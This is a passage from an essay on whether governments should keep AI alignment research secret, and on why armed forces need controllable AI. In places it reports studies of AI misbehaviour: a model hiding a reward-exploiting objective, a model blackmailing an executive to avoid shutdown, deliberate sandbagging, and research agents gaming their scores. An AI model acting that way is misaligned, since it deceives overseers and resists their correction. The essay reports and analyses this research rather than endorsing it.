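The auditing results are more attractive to a government. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. When the model began an answer, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The lens showed neither word in a normal model, and an older, simpler lens did not show them in the altered one. An intelligence agency with the better lens might therefore find a hidden objective that an agency with the older one would miss.

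Another experiment examined models that behave well because they recognise a test. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of the scenario being fake, it attempted blackmail in 13. A defence ministry checking a model before fielding it would want to know about those 13 runs. The ministry could run the same checks on a rival's model if it had the model's weights (its parameters), and several Chinese companies publish theirs. Access through a website would not be enough, because the checks require the model's internal activations.

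Knowledge of how a model represents its rules and its suspicions can also help someone to weaken its safeguards.

Finding nothing harmful with the lens does not prove that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, and that the lens can miss ideas with no single-word name.

### The 2023 debate about publishing

In 2023, after H3 had alarmed some of their colleagues, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered whether to keep work on mechanistic interpretability secret. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. They thought it could increase capability by producing an improvement directly, by inspiring capability research, or by giving developers better tools for testing changes. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it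 more capable, and the two induction-head cases were the only ones they knew of in which interpretability had inspired capability research.

They thought this record might simply reflect how little interpretability could do yet. If better tools help safety and capability in proportion, the risk grows as the field succeeds. They therefore proposed that researchers first show work that could greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They thought basic insights into how networks function carried the most risk, and detection methods such as probing carried less.

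The researchers invited to comment disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings only among its members. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought the field needed to grow and most worries about indirect effects were too speculative to act on. He made an exception for work that would directly help capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. Stephen Casper thought the field was worrying about the wrong research, since RLHF was "currently changing the world".

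Casper's point still holds three years later, because interpretability has produced nothing comparable to InstructGPT or the chatbots that followed. Hobbhahn and Chan were right that inspiration would be a route to capability, and H3's descendants are the best evidence for it. Their idea that safety and capability benefits grow in proportion looks doubtful so far, because the J-lens has helped auditing a great deal but has not been shown to improve performance. The lens has been public for only about three months, though, so it is too early to reject the idea.

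Hobbhahn and Chan rated probing as safer, but Prasad and colleagues got the most direct capability gain of 2026 by using probes as rewards. Nanda came closer when he predicted that "interpretability-assisted RLHF" would easily boost both capability and alignment, though he still wanted researchers to practise it. An official deciding in 2023 which interpretability methods to classify, with less knowledge of the field, would probably have made the same mistake as Hobbhahn and Chan and had no easy way to correct it.

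## How methods for testing models also improve them

An interpretability finding usually needs a lot of further work before it makes a model more capable, but an evaluation needs less. Developers can train a model on the same tasks that testers use to measure it, and testers who want to know the most harm a model could do have to work out how to get its best performance. How much this helps make models more capable depends on what the test measures.

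### The parts of an evaluation

*RLE-Bench* (2026) is a set of 51 tasks that test whether coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps, can do the work of a robotics engineer. It defines each task, τ, as a list of six parts:

τ = (I, E_dev, B, A, E_eval, M)

I is the written instruction. E_dev is the environment in which the agent works, such as a workspace connected to a robot simulator, and B is the agent's budget of time, steps and computing power. The agent must submit its work in the form that A sets. The verifier, M, then scores the submission in E_eval, a separate environment that the verifier controls. Testers must also choose which prompts, tools and training to use to elicit the model's ability. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its attempts.

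Reinforcement learning needs nearly all the same parts as testing, because in both a model attempts a task and something scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The instruction is to fix the bug, the environment holds the code and the tools, and the scorer runs a set of software tests. A tester runs the model a few times and reports how often the code passes. A developer might run it 64 times and reinforce the attempts that passed, or save those attempts and train another model to imitate them. In *PhoneWorld* (2026), a set of simulated phone apps, the result of the same automatic check can count towards a benchmark score or serve as a training reward of 1 or 0.

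Good tests also tend to have the right difficulty for training. A common type of reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. A benchmark that today's best models are only beginning to solve falls in that range.

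But safety testers supply only a small part of what developers train on. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000, so a hundred typical tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. An employee of a company that sells these environments estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking. Classifying every safety test would barely affect this market, except in fields where few companies build good environments.

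### Getting a model to perform

A safety test that doesn't draw out a model's ability makes the model look less dangerous than it is. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because it ran out of time or needed a second attempt.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They let each attempt use far more tokens than usual, replaced earlier work with a summary when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget. Where the usual budget varies, the gain is measured from the top of its range.

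| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the experiment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
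| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker often gets the same kind of feedback by seeing whether an attack got into a system.

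Some of these gains would be hard to use in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, but a user without feedback would not know which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks.

The scaffold can matter more than the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2 per cent with strong elicitation.

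Token budgets have also affected AISI's hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it at all.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* thinks this leaves testers with two bad options. They can miss important abilities and create false confidence, or they can end up doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". The second danger looks small for the methods McFadyen and colleagues used, which were deliberately simple. Anyone who runs an agent can think of giving it more time and more attempts. The case for secrecy would be stronger for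 a specialised scaffold that made a model much better at finding software flaws.

### Finding hidden abilities

Elicitation becomes harder if a model has learned to perform badly on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to find out whether testers could recover the hidden ability. They trained each model to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the better performance through further training, without using the password.

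On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, using only a signal for whether each answer was right and no good examples. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model found too few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

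These models were small by current standards, and an ability researchers have hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model conceals for some other reason. In a separate experiment with very small models, those that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the idea on larger models. One team secretly trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden performance of both underperforming models. But it also raised the scores of two models that were hiding nothing, by about 10 points on one task each. (Scores at tic-tac-toe rose much further, but there a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.)

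Taylor and colleagues treat these gains as a problem for detection, since they make an honest model look suspicious. The gains are also a capability externality, because a procedure for exposing hidden skill made ordinary models perform better. The 10-point figures probably overstate the benefit, since the team trained each model many times on the same example and kept the highest-scoring version. Developers also already know to train a model on good examples to improve it at a task.

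### Benchmarks as targets

A published benchmark can influence developers even if they never train on its questions, because it gives them a common measure of progress and a number to advertise. Barber and Denain report that Prime Intellect, a company that offers bounties for training environments, wants people to build on prominent benchmarks.

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, shows how quickly scores can rise. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at launch was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

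This rise does not prove that the benchmark caused the progress, because models were improving at many other things over the same period. McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on six benchmarks and found that the newer models could reliably solve more tasks on all six. People who design benchmarks also choose problems that current models fail, so scores start low and will rise if models improve for any reason.

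Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that also changed the test, addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cutting Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

To isolate the benchmark's effect, researchers would need scores on equally hard problems that no developer was targeting. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, a government test rather than a public contest, is an imperfect substitute. AISI reports that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. That suggests models would have improved a great deal without a public target, although developers have many other reasons to work on cyber skills.

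### Keeping the test data back

Training on a benchmark's questions also spoils the benchmark, because a high score may then come from memorized answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Testers can prevent this with a private test set, whose questions and answers developers never see.

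The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a testbed called the AI Technology Evaluation around this idea. Testing starts in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Organisations can contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same measures. NIST says this keeps the evaluation data out of every model's training.

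NIST's *FAQs* say that the institute will publish the results but protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that the government safeguards but does not classify. This is much less restrictive than the classified benchmarking process that the executive order of June 2026 requires for cyber capabilities. Outsiders can still learn what NIST measured and how each model did.

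Even with private test data, developers can still train for the test, because NIST publishes an evaluation plan that they can use to collect similar data. Participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the testbed does not yet show how well this approach would work for dangerous abilities. It does show that a government can stop developers from training on the test data itself without making the testing method secret.

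### Which tests give away the most

Releasing a test does more to improve models' capabilities if a high score requires a skill that people want, and if the test includes an environment and an automatic scorer that developers can use to train models.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 milestones on the way to its final objective. A developer who obtained it could train a model by rewarding it for each milestone, so the model could learn even if it never finished the attack. At least some of that skill would carry over to real networks. A foreign government can also learn something about a model's abilities from published scores, but the range itself would be far more useful for building those abilities.

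Suites of research tasks are nearly as useful for improving models. PostTrainBench, a benchmark whose results Epoch AI republishes, gives agents a fixed amount of computing power to train small language models and scores the agents by those models' average result on seven other benchmarks. An agent that gets better at this task gets better at improving AI. The public leaderboard also lists the scaffold each agent used, so readers can see which scaffolds worked best.

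Question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam are less useful for training models than tests that include a working environment. Training on a hundred questions may teach a model little beyond the hundred answers.

Honesty tests are the least useful tests for making models more capable. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes skills, or what a model can do, from propensities, or what it tends to do. Honesty tests measure propensities. Training a model on Gurnee and colleagues' test with the invented software bug might make it more likely to admit what it had done, but would not make it better at fixing software. Such training could still increase usable capability, as Prasad and colleagues' reduction in false claims did.

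Tests of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching also reveal little, unless they involve training the model to show hidden skills. Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail scenario would not teach a model to do anything an army would want. If developers trained on it, a model might learn to recognise the scenario, and the test would stop working. Testers therefore have a good reason to keep such scenarios private, but they can still publish their methods.

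## Measuring whether safety and capability can be separated

The evidence on RLHF, interpretability and evaluation comes mostly from individual methods. Researchers can test whether safety and capability go together more generally by scoring many models on both and comparing the results. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, were the first to do this systematically, in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They measured capability as performance on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is not the same as usable capability.

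### One score for capability

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most:

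capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

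The next step was to check whether models with high capability scores also did well on each safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 instead, the squared differences would add up to 26 and ρ would be −0.3. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

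Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests, correlate at 0.815.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
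| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 0.777 |
| | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 |
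| | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.373 |
| Resisting misleading text | ANLI | 0.815 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Three types of attack | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | WMDP | −0.811 to −0.875 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks measured much the same thing as the capability benchmarks. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then announce that the model was safer. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind and other developers of doing something similar by reporting results on the unambiguous half of BBQ as a safety measure. Scores on that half correlate with capability at 0.768, and BBQ's creators included it only for comparison.

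The more capable models knew more about right and wrong but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so knowledge of ethics does not necessarily lead to good behaviour. WMDP's safety score has a strong negative correlation with capability because models score higher by answering fewer of its questions correctly, which makes it a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

Sometimes the choice of metric determines whether safety appears separable from capability. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlates with accuracy at 0.955, while another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, correlates at only 0.201. A model that is 50 per cent confident in every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90 per cent confident and right nine times out of ten. But their average squared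 errors, which the Brier score measures, are 0.25 and 0.09, so the more accurate model gets the better score.

Broad labels are therefore a poor guide to whether research will advance capability. ANLI and jailbreak tests are both labelled "adversarial robustness", and the same arguments for treating that field as separate from capability apply to both, but only ANLI scores correlate with capability. An official who classified or exempted the whole field would make the wrong decision about one of them.

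### What a correlation across models cannot show

Suppose a new training method adds ten points to the safety score of all five models in the example above and leaves their capability unchanged. The rankings stay the same, so the correlation is still 0.8, even though the method improves safety alone. A low correlation doesn't show that a method leaves capability unchanged, either. A new defence against jailbreaks might also make models better at programming, and readers couldn't tell that from the table.

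Correlations can also mislead about whether a rival needs a method. Ren and colleagues argue that a property that tracks capability will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on something else. If so, a rival could get the same property by building larger models, and keeping the method secret would withhold little from it. However, their main results come from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Larger models of this kind may well score higher on MT-Bench, but a rival without instruction training might not get the same benefit from size. Among base models, which lack that training, the correlation was still 0.642, and some of the best beat many chat models. This supports Ren and colleagues' argument, though less strongly.

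The study also measured the wrong kind of capability for a debate about secrecy, because its score was built from standard benchmarks and would have missed InstructGPT's gain in usable capability. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, before the reasoning models.

Work from 2026 comes closer to answering the question about methods because it tests the same model before and after a change, as Prasad and colleagues did with their probe rewards. Ren and colleagues knew of this approach but doubted that researchers would keep using it. In earlier work on corrupted images, researchers had proposed safety measures that controlled for capability, but the field gradually returned to measures that did not.

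### Tests for a single piece of research

Two years before *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a way to judge a project by itself. They were worried about capability externalities, meaning gains in general capability that come as a side effect of safety work. Their checklist has six questions on the subject. Researchers first explain how the work improves safety more than capability and name one way it might speed capability up. Then they tick a box for each of these that applies:

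- The work makes progress on tasks that capability researchers already study.
- It helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions.
- The ability in question goes with general cognitive ability or education in people.
- The safety gain comes along with, or because of, a gain in other capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also asked researchers to measure how much a method improves both safety and capability, and to aim for a better ratio of safety gains to capability gains. The cautious course is to look for methods that leave capability unchanged.

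The checklist depends on candour, because researchers fill it in about their own work. Hou and Green (2023) completed it for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, which has no technical method, and concluded that their framework "promotes safety more than hindering it". Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for a set of text games they had helped to build for testing moral behaviour. They disclosed that they had contributed to capability research by speeding up a widely used software library to run the experiments, but judged the effect too small to tick a box. They were probably right, but a researcher who wanted to avoid a secrecy order would have an incentive to make the same judgment.

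Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research*, he argues that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that big discoveries usually have uses nobody foresaw. He would instead classify research by its own features, along two axes. The first runs from average-case work, which improves typical performance, to worst-case work on rare and serious failures. The second runs from studying a model's behaviour to studying the cognition behind it. He thinks worst-case work on cognition is the most valuable for alignment.

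A reviewer of Ngo's post reworked his axes, added two more and stressed that research should become precise. The reviewer conceded that work at the favoured end of most axes also helps capability. Work at the other end is still the worse choice, because it often suffices to advance capability but rarely to solve alignment. A commenter preferred to define alignment research by the researcher's goals. Ngo objected that someone could then read all the interpretability papers of Chris Olah, a leader in that field, without knowing whether they counted as alignment research. That definition would be useless to a government, because a rival can use a method whatever its inventor intended.

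The three tests give different answers when applied to methods with published results:

| Method | Checklist | Ngo's axes | Ratio of safety gain to capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Flags it, since it aims at helpfulness and following instructions | Capability end of both: average-case and about behaviour | Clears it on benchmarks that fell; flags it if usable capability counts |
| Probes as rewards | Unclear, since fewer false claims can mean more accuracy or more honesty | Split: about cognition, but average-case | Depends on the benchmark |
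| Adversarial training (training image classifiers on deliberately misleading images) | Clears it | Split: worst-case, but about behaviour | Clears it, since ordinary accuracy falls |

The ratio of safety gain to capability change is unreliable when the capability change is close to zero, because a little noise in the test can flip its sign. The probe rewards cut Gemma's false claims by 58 per cent. In the same relative terms, Gemma's score rose by 1.0 per cent on GSM8K and fell by 2.9 per cent on MMLU, so the ratio is about 60 on GSM8K and −20 on MMLU. Reporting the two changes separately makes more sense.

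The methods disagree about RLHF because they define capability differently. RLHF passes the ratio test only if capability means scores on academic benchmarks. The case for secrecy depends on usable capability, and by that definition the checklist and Ngo's axes correctly place RLHF on the capability side.

None of the tests measures military value. Adversarial training passes nearly all of them, but an army might still want image recognition that camouflage cannot fool. Anomaly detection, which spots unusual inputs or activity, has the same problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged that it improves the balance between safety and capability, but noted in the same assessment that a totalitarian regime could use it to entrench itself.

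### The case for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post published soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models, treats capability gains as an advantage of safety work rather than a drawback. It argues that companies will build more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so the best safety technique would also make models more capable, because companies would then have to adopt it to compete. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading laboratory uses, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 per cent of whom disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

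The post also cites experiments in which Anthropic found that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Its other main example is weaker, because the post attributes o1's gains in safety and capability to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, and DeepSeek later built a strong reasoning model by rewarding final answers.

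One commenter replied that in RLHF, capability comes from raters who prefer helpful answers, and safety from raters who prefer harmless ones. If raters cared only about helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, so the safety part still reduces capability somewhat. Another commenter said that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. The post's defenders accepted that point.

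A third critic objected that when a technique makes AI more valuable, companies have a reason to build more of it sooner, which makes the situation worse as long as nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe. The critic gave the example of spambots, which RLHF can help people build as well as catch, and thought building them was easier. The defenders replied that the race to build AI would go on anyway.

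Which side is right depends on how much a technique speeds up the race and how far its safety benefits carry over to more advanced systems. RLHF sped up commercial investment, though Christiano and his critic could not agree by how much, and even the post's supporters expect RLHF to stop working on much more capable systems. This evidence favors the critic's view of RLHF. The argument for a negative tax would be much stronger for a technique that prevented serious failures in advanced systems.

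A negative alignment tax supports the first premise of the case for secrecy, which is that an alignment method raises usable capability. But it also means that companies and rivals will look for the same method even if they have no interest in safety, so a government is less likely to be the only one to have it.

### When AI does the alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to hand some alignment research to AI agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, and worked on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

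Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks' own data.

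The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gaps they closed. A method that closed 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 of three gaps would have a geometric mean of 0.29, compared with an ordinary average of 0.37. If a method failed to improve any one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero.

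The agents also had to preserve the model's capabilities, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered its score on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, a test of following instructions. This check could detect an alignment tax but not a capability externality, because a method that made the model much more capable would have passed. It could also have missed damage to skills that the three benchmarks don't measure.

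For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety research experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

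Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The people submitted one idea each time and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' winning score was the best of about 150, which favours methods that scored well by chance. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an automated audit of behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used this kind of audit to choose its examples, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

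Safety can still be separated from capability in the methods that the agents found. Anyone can test a model before and after training, as Chen and colleagues did, and could add a check for capability gains. Separating the two is much harder for the agents themselves, because reading papers, proposing training methods and improving a score are general research skills. Only the benchmarks made this work alignment research, and in PostTrainBench agents already do a very similar task with capability as the goal. Chen and colleagues worry that automation may help alignment less than it helps capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

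The study also weakens the case for classifying this kind of method. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing used to train and test the models. A rival with a comparable model could repeat the search for little more than that, and Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks. Secrecy might still protect methods for addressing failures that nobody knows how to measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets a much higher standard, AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and treats judging the quality of its work as a central difficulty, which agents do not avoid by improving a benchmark score.

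### Sorting alignment research by capability yield

The table below ranks areas of alignment research by how much they are likely to add to general or usable capability. Before-and-after tests of a method are the best evidence, and correlations between models are weaker. Hendrycks contributed to *Safetywashing*, the checklist and several of the judgments about particular areas, so these sources are not independent. The entry for power-averseness, which means training models not to acquire more power than a task needs, is based on a prediction rather than measurements. The prediction, from a post Hendrycks co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, is that such training would make models less valuable, especially in war.

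| Area | Likely yield | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human or AI feedback | High | Raters preferred InstructGPT to a far larger model; preference benchmarks correlate with capability at 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Cyber ranges and research tasks with automatic scoring | High | Developers can train on them directly, though no experiment has isolated the gain |
| Automated alignment research | High for the agents, unknown for their methods | The agents use general research skills; Chen and colleagues checked only for capability losses |
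| Supervising models on hard tasks, including step-by-step rewards | Medium to high | Step-by-step rewards helped to pick correct mathematics solutions, but DeepSeek managed without them; GPQA and QuALITY track capability closely |
| Reducing false claims | Medium, mostly usable capability | Probe rewards cut Gemma's false claims by 58 per cent with little change on benchmarks |
| Interpretability for understanding models | Low so far, with occasional larger gains | Induction heads influenced H3; work on attention sinks helped to explain a gate that added about two points |
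| Anomaly detection | Low | Hendrycks and Mazeika show that it can improve without much gain in accuracy |
| Honesty and resistance to sycophancy | Low | More capable models were more sycophantic; Hendrycks warns that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Low | Correlations with capability of −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Adversarial training of image classifiers | Negative for ordinary accuracy | It lowers accuracy and costs more to train, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika |
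| Power-averseness | Probably negative | Judgment only: it restricts what a model can do |
| Removing knowledge useful for weapons | Negative by design | Success means the model knows less; WMDP scores fall as capability rises |

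## Why armed forces need AI systems they can control

Armed forces judge a weapon partly by what it can do and partly by whether its users can direct and stop it. In October 1944, the American submarine USS *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it. The torpedo was fast and its warhead worked, but the crew could not stop it. An AI system that its operators cannot direct is a similar liability. It may attack the wrong target, or commanders may leave it unused because they fear that it will. Better control therefore adds to military power by letting armed forces use more of what their systems can do.

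### Four parts of control

Controllability is the degree to which operators can direct, limit and stop a system and predict what it will do. Armed forces need it for at least four purposes, and different alignment methods serve each one.

| What an army needs | Example of a failure | Alignment work that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports a sighting that never happened | Training from feedback; probes that detect false claims; evaluation |
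| Obedience to the chain of command | A model puts a junior user's request above a commander's order | Training on whose instructions take priority; audits for hidden objectives |
| Resistance to enemy manipulation | A captured document contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them | Adversarial training; defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection; anomaly detection |
| A way to halt the system | An agent works around an order to stop | Monitoring; training to accept correction; tests in which a model faces shutdown |

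Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly improve an AI agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent plans a supply convoy in 100 steps, and any single mistake ruins the plan. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

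The four needs can conflict. An enemy who can forge a stop order can switch off a whole fleet of drones, and a model that accepts correction from whoever holds the controls will accept it from someone who has stolen them. Alignment training alone does not solve this problem, because verifying who sent an order takes ordinary security engineering. Halting a system does not always require alignment research either. An operator can cut the power to a model on a single server, but not to a drone that has lost radio contact.

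Current tests also fall well short of what a weapon would need. In 180 runs of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail. But when a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is 1.7 per cent for 180 runs. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses, the tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, in conditions that resemble the battlefield.

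### What military rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also refers to the department's 2020 AI principles, one of which, "governable", calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways.

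The directive's terms are still in dispute. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the strategy's promise to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and its instruction to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This clause concerns the military's relation to its supplier, rather than the relation between operator and weapon that the older rules mostly address.

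The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, combines the two concerns. It requires national-security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is very close to the minimal definition of alignment. It uses controllability in a narrower sense, to mean being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on.

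The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on all four properties. This is the best official evidence that alignment work has military value, and it supports the first premise of the case for secrecy. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source technology and to buy from several suppliers, so it relies on methods that many companies share. It orders a classified annex and calls for standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". The public text does not order anyone to classify alignment methods, though outsiders cannot tell what the annex covers.

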